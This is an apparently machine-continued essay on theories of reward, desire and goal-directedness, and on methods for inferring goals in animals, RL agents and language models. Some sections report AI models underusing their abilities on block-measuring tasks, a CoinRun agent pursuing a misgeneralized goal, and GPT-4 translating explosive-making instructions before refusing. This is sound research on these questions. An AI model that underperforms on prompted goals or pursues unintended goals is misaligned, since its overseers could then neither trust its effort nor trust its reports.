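Both sides rely on describing the pull of a drug as an exaggerated expectation. Pober acknowledges that he is translating the findings of Berridge and Robinson, who think the relevant brain systems do something else. If incentive salience is not a prediction of reward, the pull may be neither the reward the addicted person expects nor the reward they receive, and we could not use either theory to determine how much of it to count as desire.

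### Teaching and being the target

In reinforcement learning, reward is both the signal the learner learns from and the target it pursues, and de Font-Reaulx argues that it is hard to find anything in people that plays both roles. A learning signal should be simple enough to be innate, like the response to sugar or pain. But people pursue things such as truth, fairness and their children's happiness.

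One answer is that reward is the innate signal. This fits the standard learning rule well, and many neuroscientists seem to assume it. It implies that science and love are only ways of getting more of the signals that food, sex and safety produce, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. De Font-Reaulx objects that we regard such behavior as a disorder, and that people can resist it when they think about it. This is a good objection to treating the signal as the target of human action, though not to its role in learning.

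Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, also doubt that innate signals are enough. Evolution clearly provided some, such as those for hunger. But a hamburger may be worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and nothing to a committed vegetarian. Reinforcement learning can treat hunger as part of the learner's environment, but moral convictions are harder to treat that way.

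Their alternative starts from the body's *setpoints*, the levels of water, temperature and so on that it tries to maintain. Reward is the reduction in the distance between the animal's present state and its setpoints:

reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water. Measured as a straight line, its distance from its setpoints is √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16. Reward is the reduction in this distance, so nothing outside the animal has to supply the reward value. A unit of food would reduce the distance to 3, for a reward of about 0.16. A unit of water would reduce it to √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, for a reward of about 0.93. Water is therefore worth more to this animal, though each further unit of water is worth less than the last.

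Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also learn setpoints for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status. This would explain why someone might work for years to climb a mountain or solve a puzzle with no reward except finishing. De Font-Reaulx raises two objections to theories of this kind. First, learning a new goal seems to require a target that makes one goal better to learn than another, but in these theories goals are supposed to provide the target. Second, wanting to prove a famous conjecture seems to work very differently from wanting calories, so it is doubtful that both can serve as the simple signal in the learning rule. The first objection seems more serious. Juechems and Summerfield could reply that innate setpoints guide the learning of new ones, but then they would have to explain how a goal like moral worth becomes more than a means to food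 and safety.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own answer, *evidentialism*, is that reward signals teach by providing evidence about a hidden quantity he calls *basic value*, and that this quantity, not the signals, is the target. He compares this to judging distance by sight. Light on the retina changes our estimate of how far away something is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. Similarly, the taste of cheese changes the mouse's estimate of how good cheese is, but the mouse is not trying to produce the taste signal.

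Formally, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u of each step. The agent never observes θ. It receives a signal o, which it can use in the ordinary temporal-difference rule:

error = o + γV(next) − V(now)

The only change is that o replaces r. If o equals u on average, the estimates still approach the true values under the usual technical conditions. Suppose an apple has a basic value of 0.6 and produces signals of 0.4 and 0.8 equally often. With small enough corrections, the estimate settles close to 0.6. But if a donut has a basic value of 0.2 and always produces a signal of 1, the estimate settles at 1, and this learning rule never corrects it.

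People can also correct an estimate of value by other means. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone who wants a donut reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less. He thinks the new information changes the estimate directly, without the person tasting the donut again. Similarly, he thinks a person in a case of wireheading who knows that an electrode is producing the reward signal can discount it, as we discount an optical illusion. This seems to fit the woman with the thalamic electrode who begged her family to limit her access to it, but she also kept demanding it back. Knowing about an illusion does not usually make it go away, and a misleading reward signal may still motivate someone who no longer trusts it.

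De Font-Reaulx answers the objection that this is no longer reinforcement learning by arguing that the standard theory is a special case, in which the signal always equals basic value. A harder objection is that his theory seems to require a real property of goodness in the world for the signals to be evidence about. He denies this, because basic value is whatever quantity a mind represents as its target and uses to regulate motivation. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximize holiness, and argues that we can explain everything Kurt does by what he represents as holy, even if nothing is holy.

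This reply saves the explanation of Kurt's behavior, but it makes it harder to understand how the signals could be evidence. A signal can be biased only relative to a correct value. If holiness does not exist, no signal can be accurate about it on average, so the proof that the estimates approach the truth does not apply to Kurt. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything makes such estimates accurate. Carruthers's view would supply survival and reproduction as the standard of accuracy, but then someone who cared more about truth than about having children might be making a mistake.

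Evidentialism also gives everyone the same ultimate target. De Font-Reaulx accepts this and says that no motivation is purely an end or purely a means, because all motivations track expected basic value. So "basic value" is a true but not very informative answer to the question of what the mouse wants, and we still have to find out what the mouse has learned to regard as valuable.

### Why a game player might have goals and an image classifier might not

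Dretske also had a theory of action, which Butlin (2022) revises in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* to apply to computers. Butlin illustrates the original theory with a bird that learns to peck at red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state, partly because of this correlation. For Dretske, this is enough for the pecking to be an action.

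Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets this condition. AlexNet was trained by *supervised learning*, in which a training procedure compares the network's answer for each image with the correct label and adjusts the network accordingly. Some pattern inside AlexNet came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the answer "panda" because of this correlation. Yet AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything.

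He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels and the score. DQN could not tell from the score which move would have been right, and each move changed what appeared on the screen next. To do well, it had to learn moves that earned nothing immediately but led to positions where it could score. AlexNet did not have to learn anything similar, because its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next.

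Butlin concludes that an agent's learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*. It must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and tend to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. A part of a system, such as the heart, can have a function without this kind of learning, but only a whole system that learns in this way has goals. The system need not have these goals in mind, and its behavior can be habitual rather than goal-directed. In this sense, the network that ran to the empty corner had goals, whatever it represented. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* makes the stronger claim that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment may act for reasons.

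Butlin's condition excludes some reinforcement learners. In a *bandit* problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like slot machines, and its choices do not change the situation it faces. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are not generally agents. Language models are harder to classify. He argues that a model with only pretraining is not an agent, because its predictions never affect the text it sees next in training. In reinforcement learning, each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so it seems to qualify. But if a whole answer counts as one action, which the grader scores once, the task looks more like a bandit problem. Training on long tasks, where the model acts and sees the results, would meet the condition more clearly.

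### When the reward signal is switched off

Engineers sometimes stop rewarding a network once it performs well enough and let it run with a fixed policy. Its behavior in any given situation stays the same, but these theories differ on whether it still has desires or goals.

On the action-based theory, if the network had desires during training, it keeps them, because it has the same dispositions and whatever beliefs it had before. It is unclear whether a network that maps pictures of mazes to moves has beliefs at all.

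Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that the network loses its desires, because no representation of cheese can now contribute to a reward signal. If the engineers have only paused training, a defender could reply that the network keeps its desires, as a person does under a drug that briefly blocks learning. This reply fails if they have deleted the code that computed the reward. It is also doubtful that the network ever had such desires, because the code rewarded it for reaching the cheese whether or not anything inside it represented cheese. At most, the network and the training code together constituted the cheese as a reward.

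Pober's theory applies differently to different networks. DQN chooses moves by estimating the future reward from each one, and it continues to do so after training ends, so in that sense it still expects reward. But Pober also says that a desire is a standing state that turns cues into learning signals, and a frozen network has no learning signals. A network that only outputs moves, without estimating reward, would meet neither part of his definition of desire.

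In de Font-Reaulx's view, switching off the reward signal removes only a source of evidence about value. A network that represents value could still pursue what it represents as valuable, just as someone who closes their eyes still has an opinion about how far away the table is. Juechems and Summerfield's theory is harder to apply because it assumes that reward comes from the agent's own setpoints, and a network that received its reward from outside code may never have had setpoints.

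Butlin thinks that a network frozen after training is still an agent because its learning history still explains what it does. If agency depended on the capacity to learn, an untrained network making random moves would already be an agent, and it would stop being one just as it became good at the task. On his view, a network becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one afterward.

Because Butlin's theory relies on a system's history, it can classify two networks differently even if they would behave identically in every situation. If engineers train a second network, by supervised learning, to copy the first one's moves, Butlin says that only the original is an agent. The copy's learning process was not sensitive to where the moves led, although the moves were in its training data partly because they led to high scores. Butlin accepts this consequence, but it means that nobody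 could tell from the networks' behavior which of them has goals.

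## Inferring goals from behavior and testing the inference

On Butlin's theory, two networks can make the same moves in every situation even though only one of them has goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would treat them alike. He thinks it is reasonable to ascribe beliefs and goals to a system whenever doing so is useful for predicting its behavior, regardless of its history or inner workings. He calls this way of predicting behavior the *intentional stance* and contrasts it with the physical stance, which means predicting behavior from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

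*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it falls along a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the goal "keep the room at about 20 degrees" and the rule "heat whenever it is colder than 20 degrees" are about equally simple and predict much the same behavior. The mechanical description of a program that plays Go is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

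Realists about goals reply that successful prediction is not enough to show that a system has a goal. Portia spiders hunt by making long detours around obstacles, often losing sight of their prey on the way, and they seem to study the terrain before they set off. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports experiments suggesting that the spiders follow a simple rule, turning one way or another according to the horizontal lines they can see, although it is natural to describe them as planning a route. He thinks that if goal-directedness is a real property, goal-directed systems most likely share an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behavior.

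Dennett has an answer to the spider example. If the spider follows a rule about lines, an experimenter could presumably arrange lines that lead nowhere, and the rule would predict the spider's behavior better than the supposed plan would. So the example mostly counts against ascribing goals after too little testing. The two views disagree only about a system that behaves in every test as if it had a goal but does not represent one. Okasha points out that no experiment on behavior could settle that case.

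He also mentions a problem for anyone who identifies a system's goal with the result it reliably produces. A salmon may swim toward the stream where it hatched even if the stream has since dried up. It never gets there, but the stream still seems to be its goal.

### Three readings of a left turn

A more practical difficulty is that many goals fit the same behavior. Suppose an agent turns left at every junction. At least three explanations fit:

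| Explanation | Reward for left | Reward for right | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is rational and likes left | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| It is anti-rational and dislikes left | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| It has a reflex and no preference | 0 | 0 | Turns left regardless of reward |

All three predict that it will turn left next time, so watching it at a thousand more junctions would not help.

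*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the usual method for inferring a reward from behavior. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it, which look for a reward function that makes the observed behavior better than the alternatives. The inferred reward can be ambiguous in two ways. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which action is best. The second arises when two possible rewards always occur together in the agent's environment, as when the cheese is always in the corner. In principle, an observer can remove the second ambiguity by watching an agent that behaves optimally in enough different environments.

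Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a third kind, which more environments do not necessarily remove. It arises because real agents do not behave optimally, and people in particular make systematic mistakes. An observer therefore has to infer two things at once, the reward R and the *planner* p, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior. The observer knows only the resulting policy:

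p(R) = policy

For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward, as the reflex in the table does.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this does not help:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no explanation can be much simpler than a description of the policy alone.
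2. Anyone who has a description of the policy can turn it into a reflex with very little extra code. They can just as easily turn it into a perfectly rational agent that likes exactly what it does. So these two explanations are among the simplest.
3. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code. So every explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple.

The third step means that we cannot use simplicity to determine whether the agent likes left or dislikes it. The first two mean that the simplest explanations tend to be ones in which nobody ever makes a mistake. A sensible account of a person's goals has to include their mistakes, and these are complicated. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

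The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. As support, they note that people's judgments of rationality vary a lot and that nobody has found a simple way to derive someone's goals from their behavior.

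The result also concerns only what an observer can learn from behavior. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person has gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is roughly rational that they did not get from observation. Dennett's intentional stance includes such an assumption, because it means treating the system as a rational agent. This assumption excludes the anti-rational explanation from the start. Excluding it seems reasonable, but the behavior itself does not justify doing so.

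The three explanations make the same predictions, so the choice between them matters mainly when we want to help the agent. We would clear the path to the left if the first explanation were right, and block that path if the second were.

### Spoiling the outcome

An experimenter can intervene as well as watch. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. An experimenter can use artificial light to find out whether the plankton are following the light or something that usually changes with it. This is like moving the cheese out of the corner. Such a test can show which feature of the world controls the behavior, but following the light could still be a reflex.

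Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to distinguish actions aimed at an outcome from mere responses to a situation. A full experiment with two actions and two foods has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns that the left lever gives sugar pellets and the right lever gives grain pellets.
2. The experimenter takes the levers away, lets the rat eat sugar, and then gives it an injection that makes it feel sick. After this has happened a few times, the rat refuses sugar but still eats grain. (Another method is to let the rat eat as much sugar as it wants just before the test.)
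3. The levers return, but neither of them gives any food.

The last stage is important because the rat gets no food, as in tests of Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, so it cannot adjust by trial and error and can only use what it already knows.

As with the salt lever, nothing since training has changed the levers' stored values, so a rat that chose by these values alone, or by reflex, would press both levers equally. If the rat presses the left lever less, it must somehow have combined two facts that it learned separately: the left lever gives sugar, and sugar is now disgusting. The right lever lets the experimenter check that the rat isn't just unwell or less hungry.

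Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a simpler version in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet and received another kind without pressing. Some rats then became sick after eating the pellets they had pressed for, and others after eating the other kind. In a test without food, the first group pressed less than the second. This was hard to explain if reward only strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, as the traditional theory held, because the rat would then learn nothing about which food its pressing produces.

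Okasha describes two criteria that Dickinson later proposed for goal-directed action. Under the *desire criterion*, the action must depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, which devaluation tests. Under the *belief criterion*, the action must depend on the causal relation between the action and its outcome. An experimenter can test this by making the food depend on a different action, or by giving it equally often whether or not the rat presses the lever. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria.

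Okasha thinks the belief criterion is too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn that doing one thing causes another. That may be right about whether an animal has any goals at all. But the criterion is useful for finding out what its goal is, because a lever can attract a rat that has no idea what pressing it does, as the sign-trackers showed. Devaluing sugar could also make such a lever less attractive, because the lever reminds the rat of sugar. One way to avoid this problem is to have the rat push a single pole to the left for sugar and to the right for grain. The pole predicts both foods, so its attraction cannot explain why the rat pushes it one way rather than the other.

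The same action can pass the devaluation test early in training and fail it later. In an experiment that Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned food with 100 lever presses pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses did not. Dickinson calls the later behavior a *habit*. Both groups had received the same reward for the same action, so an observer could not have told from the reward or from the pressing before devaluation which rats were still working for the food.

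But more training does not always produce a habit. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats trained on two actions, each earning a different food, still passed the test after long training, while rats trained on only one action did not. Failing the test is therefore better evidence about how the animal controls one action in one setting than about what it wants in general, since an overtrained rat may refuse the food and still press the lever that used to produce it.

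A rat might also fail because it has not yet learned that the outcome's value has changed. For example, rats that became hungry or full after training often did not change how hard they worked for a food until they had eaten it in their new state. The experimenter therefore has to let the rat experience the food in its new state and check afterwards that the rat refuses it.

None of this completely removes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. An anti-rational rat that always did what it liked least, and that liked sugar better after being sick, would also press the left lever less and refuse the sugar. The reason to reject this explanation is biological, since animals that sought out whatever poisoned them would not survive for long. We may not have a comparable reason to reject it for an artificial agent.

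### Agents and devices

Devaluation is hard to apply to a system like the maze network. Experimenters can't lower the value of the cheese for a network with a fixed policy, and the network may not represent the cheese's current value at all. Researchers have instead tried to measure how well a goal explains an artificial system's behavior.

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation. A *device* responds directly to its inputs, while an *agent* acts to achieve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Before seeing any behavior, they give the two kinds equal probability. They then use Bayes' rule:

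probability of agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behavior if the system is an agent, averaged over possible goals, and D is the probability of the same behavior if the system is a device, averaged over possible sets of responses.

The test case was a triangle moving around a small grid with four colored balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. Each possible device chose its next move based on its last move and what was directly in front of it. The numbers below measure how surprising each path was under each explanation (the negative natural logarithm of its probability), so lower is better.

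| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference of about 6.9 for the straight path means the path was roughly 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The slow path also favored an agent, because that balloon was so hard to reach that a device was unlikely to do it. The random path fitted both explanations badly, but the method still gave a 92% probability to a device because it allowed only these two explanations.

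This suggests a way to test whether the maze network runs to the corner because of a goal or a habit. The goal "reach the top right corner" and the habit "move up or to the right whenever possible" predict the same moves in many mazes, but they predict different moves in a maze where the only route to the corner first leads down and to the left.

Whether an agent or a device better explains a path can depend heavily on which explanations the observer allows. One path went most of the way to one balloon and then turned toward another. If agents could change their goals, the path had a surprise of 30.3 for an agent and 64.5 for a device. If agents had to keep the same goal, the surprise for an agent rose to 92.1, and a device became the better explanation. The method also models mistakes as random. A mediocre chess player who keeps falling for the same trap is trying to win, but the repeated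 error would look like evidence against that goal.

### A score for a particular goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a system a score for each possible goal, based on how much better the goal predicts its behavior than random guessing does. They represent a goal by a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. An agent pursuing it could be more or less competent, so they consider a range of models in which

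probability of an action ∝ e^(β × expected utility)

When β is 0, the agent acts at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, uses the model with the β that best predicts the behavior. It is the average log probability of the system's actions under that model, minus their average log probability under random choice.

In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best β is ln 2, which gives the two actions weights of 2 and 0.5, so the predicted probability of going toward the cheese is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Under this prediction, the average log probability of the mouse's actions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Under a prediction of random choice, it is ln 0.5, or about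 −0.69. The score is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score about 0.69.

A mouse that always moved away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. This would make the scores easier to read, but it amounts to assuming that the mouse isn't anti-rational.

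The same calculation shows what moving the cheese achieves. Take a mouse that always goes right:

| Where the cheese is | Score for getting cheese | Score for reaching the right side |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On either side equally often | 0 | 0.69 |

In the first setting, the two goals predict the mouse's behavior equally well. In the second, the mouse gets the cheese half the time, no better than chance, and only the goal of reaching the right side still predicts what it does. The score therefore depends on the setting as well as the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might be one that keeps predicting behavior well across such changes in setting.

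The score also does not separate ends from means. If a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it provably scores at least as high for the earlier outcome. For example, a mouse that can eat cheese only by reaching a certain square will score at least as high for reaching the square as for eating. A high score for reaching the square does not show that the mouse wants to be there for its own sake.

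Some possible goals are also uninformative. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly those actions, just as any policy gets full reward if the reward is +1 for whatever it prescribes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very useful. The observer has to choose outcomes beyond the system's own actions, and might leave out the one that matters.

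They tested their method only in a small simulated grid. As they made the system's actions more random, its score fell toward 0. The score for the specified goal also fell when they enlarged the target area, because more policies could then reach it by accident. The second drop makes more sense if the score measures evidence of a goal than if it measures how much the system wants something, since an easy goal can matter to someone as much as a hard one.

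### Ability and effort in language models

A language model may fail at a task because it cannot do it or because it does not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with this measure:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

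In a made-up example, a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model could reach 17 cm if it used its abilities fully. If it reaches 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over the random average, so it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. A weaker model that could reach only 16 cm, and does, scores 1 even though its tower is shorter.

The difficult part is finding out what a model could do. In the full task, the model had three to five simulated blocks and could measure each one as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The team first asked it to estimate only the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of the same size in the full task. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances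 and distracting passages from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

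The scores measured more than ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower to instructions, but they scored lower because they did no better than other models when they also had to decide what to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and in a similar order, with some exceptions, when tested on whether they would rebuild a tower that fell down. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

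These results depend on the assumption that a model tries harder at a short task than at a long one. The team checked that the amount of text the models had to handle did not explain the fall in performance. But developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring may be pursuing a different goal rather than pursuing the prompted one weakly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. All eight models are now far behind the best ones, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method could still be useful, although it cannot reveal a goal that nobody has thought to test.

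Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such unintended influences. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate mazes written as text. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. This suggests that it was not simply defaulting to one direction, as the always-left agent might be.

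In some mazes, the model needed a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the team removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75% were toward the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short, but one had a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

The prompt explained what keys and doors were for, so the model may have treated the key as a likely means to the goal without checking for a door. Its behavior therefore does not establish that it wanted keys. One test would be to tell the model that the key does nothing. If it then stopped going for the key, it had probably only mistaken the key for a means to the goal. If it continued, something more like a habit or an attraction would be a better explanation.

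### Guaranteeing the outcome

An experimenter can also guarantee an outcome instead of spoiling it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would no longer prefer that action to some alternative once the alternative was guaranteed to produce the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

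This can be tested without knowing what the agent believes or wants, by holding the outcome fixed and seeing whether the behavior changes. Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun, a video game that Langosco and colleagues also used to study misgeneralized goals. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end once it had the coin.

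Researchers also tried the method on GPT-4. A user said they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin if they were not allergic to it. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user said "banana", but not when the user said "apple".

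The test went wrong, or at least became hard to interpret, when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added the explosive's name and said they already knew how to make it. Since GPT-4's behavior changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implies that it had intended to teach the user to make the explosive.

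Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, so the new sentence changed its beliefs. Or it may have recognized their purpose all along, and the new sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. On the first explanation, GPT-4 did not intend to teach the user anything dangerous, but on the second it may have.

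Choosing between such explanations is easier with animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can be fairly sure an animal is motivated by things like food, danger and mating, and can use this to work out what it believes. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit its behavior. Adding a sentence can also change several things at once, so it is a much less precise intervention than moving a coin.

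The definition is also very permissive. It implies that a thermostat intends the room to be warm, because the thermostat stops heating if another heater keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a wide range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for more rational ones. They prove that the test matches what an agent intends from its own point of view if the agent would respond optimally to every possible change in its environment. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting this condition for the test to be informative, but the translation example gives some reason to doubt this.

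### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

In both the balloon experiment and the mouse example, the result depended on which goals the observer considered. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that this dependence is unavoidable and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On Dennett's view, several ascriptions can be equally good if each predicts well in its own context. A measure based on this view can therefore show only how well a formal model fits a system, not what the system's goal really is.

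Their examples show how much the observer has to decide. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse searching for it looks no different from one that is wandering. If there are two mice, what each should do may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. The most general problem is deciding how specific the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win in under an hour.

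I think the best reply is that although an experimenter has to choose which goals to compare, the system's behavior determines which prediction is right when two of those goals predict different behavior. For example, the hypothesis that the maze network was pursuing cheese predicted that it would run to the cheese, but it ran to the empty corner.

According to this reply, the maze without cheese shows only that some situations provide no evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues already interpret their score this way, and say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean that the goal is absent. An experimenter can look for evidence by putting cheese in the maze. To test for a more specific goal, the experimenter can swap the piece of cheese for another, or feed the mouse beforehand to see whether it still runs.

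Arghal and colleagues mention an earlier proof that an observer who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal from its behavior. The proof assumes that the agent is optimal, sees everything relevant and generalizes perfectly. They doubt that this is true of language models, so they combine behavioral tests with evidence from inside the model. Rajcic and Søgaard are skeptical about that too, but they accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

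Even with this reply, the assumption that an agent is roughly rational has to come from somewhere other than its behavior. There may also be no fact about exactly how specific some goals are. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that is looking for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. An experimenter could offer it a yellow block of wax. If the mouse ran to the wax and then ignored it, it might have wanted cheese and mistaken the wax for it, or it might have wanted something yellow and lost interest on arrival. The experimenter would need another test to decide between these explanations.

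## Looking for goals in learned internal representations

The brain of a mouse that wants cheese presumably differs in some way from the brain of a mouse that wants anything yellow. Finding that difference could settle questions that behavior leaves open, or at least make some experiments unnecessary. Neuroscientists can record from many neurons at once, and anyone can inspect the numbers inside a language model whose developer has published its parameters.

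Researchers looking for goals should examine what learning has changed rather than the mechanism that delivers reward. In the maze network, the parameters contain whatever leads it to the empty corner, while code outside the network supplied the reward. What is learned and what delivers reward are harder to separate in an animal, because the dopamine neurons that drive learning and the connections they have changed are in the same brain. Even so, in either case a researcher could in principle identify a goal from the learned part without knowing anything about the reward.

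### What a goal would look like inside

Abel and Ho describe goals as representations that control behavior rationally and combine with other representations. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston Marathon without getting injured will start to stretch after learning that stretching prevents injuries. A mere habit of running would not change in response to that information.

Combining goals also differs from combining the behavior they produce. In their example, a rat sometimes wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and sometimes the big piece and a small pink one. If we average the two routes, the detours can cancel out, and the rat walks straight to the big piece. If we combine the two goals, the rat collects all three pieces. If an experimenter could activate two of a rat's inner states at once, a trip to all three pieces would be evidence that the states were goals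 and not stored movements.

Abel and Ho borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but have the same meaning. A reward value is likewise only a form, so a researcher who finds one in a brain or a network still has to work out which preferences it expresses.

Some goals also cannot be expressed in this form. Abel and Ho report a proof that some ways of dividing policies into good and bad cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the present situation. Suppose a mouse passes two junctions on every run, and a run is good only if the mouse turns the same way at both. Let left and right earn a and b at the first junction, and c and d at the second. The good runs earn a + c and b + d, and the bad runs earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the good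 runs cannot both earn more than the bad ones. A search for a value attached to each turn would therefore miss this goal. But if the mouse's representation of the second junction included its first turn, a reward of 1 for matching turns would be enough to express the goal.

### Neurons that follow value

Researchers looking for value in a brain first infer it from choices. Suppose a monkey choosing between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice picks each equally often. A drop of grape juice is then worth three times as much to this monkey as a drop of apple juice, and the researchers can look for neurons whose firing tracks value on that scale.

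Researchers have found many neurons that represent value in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) describes three groups of neurons there in monkeys choosing between juices. One group represents the value of one of the offers, another represents which juice the monkey chose, and the third represents the value of the chosen offer. Since these are the inputs and outputs of a decision, the comparison may happen in the same region. Weak electrical stimulation disrupted the monkeys' comparison of values but did not change the values of the offers. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that other stimulation experiments have causally linked the activity representing offer values to choices.

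Some of these neurons also seem to pass a kind of devaluation test. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories about this region, reports that neurons that respond to an odor predicting a certain juice respond less after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes imaging studies of people in which activity in the same few regions follows the subjective value of money, tastes, smells and attractive faces. In one area, activity tracks the rate at which people trade money for looking at attractive faces.

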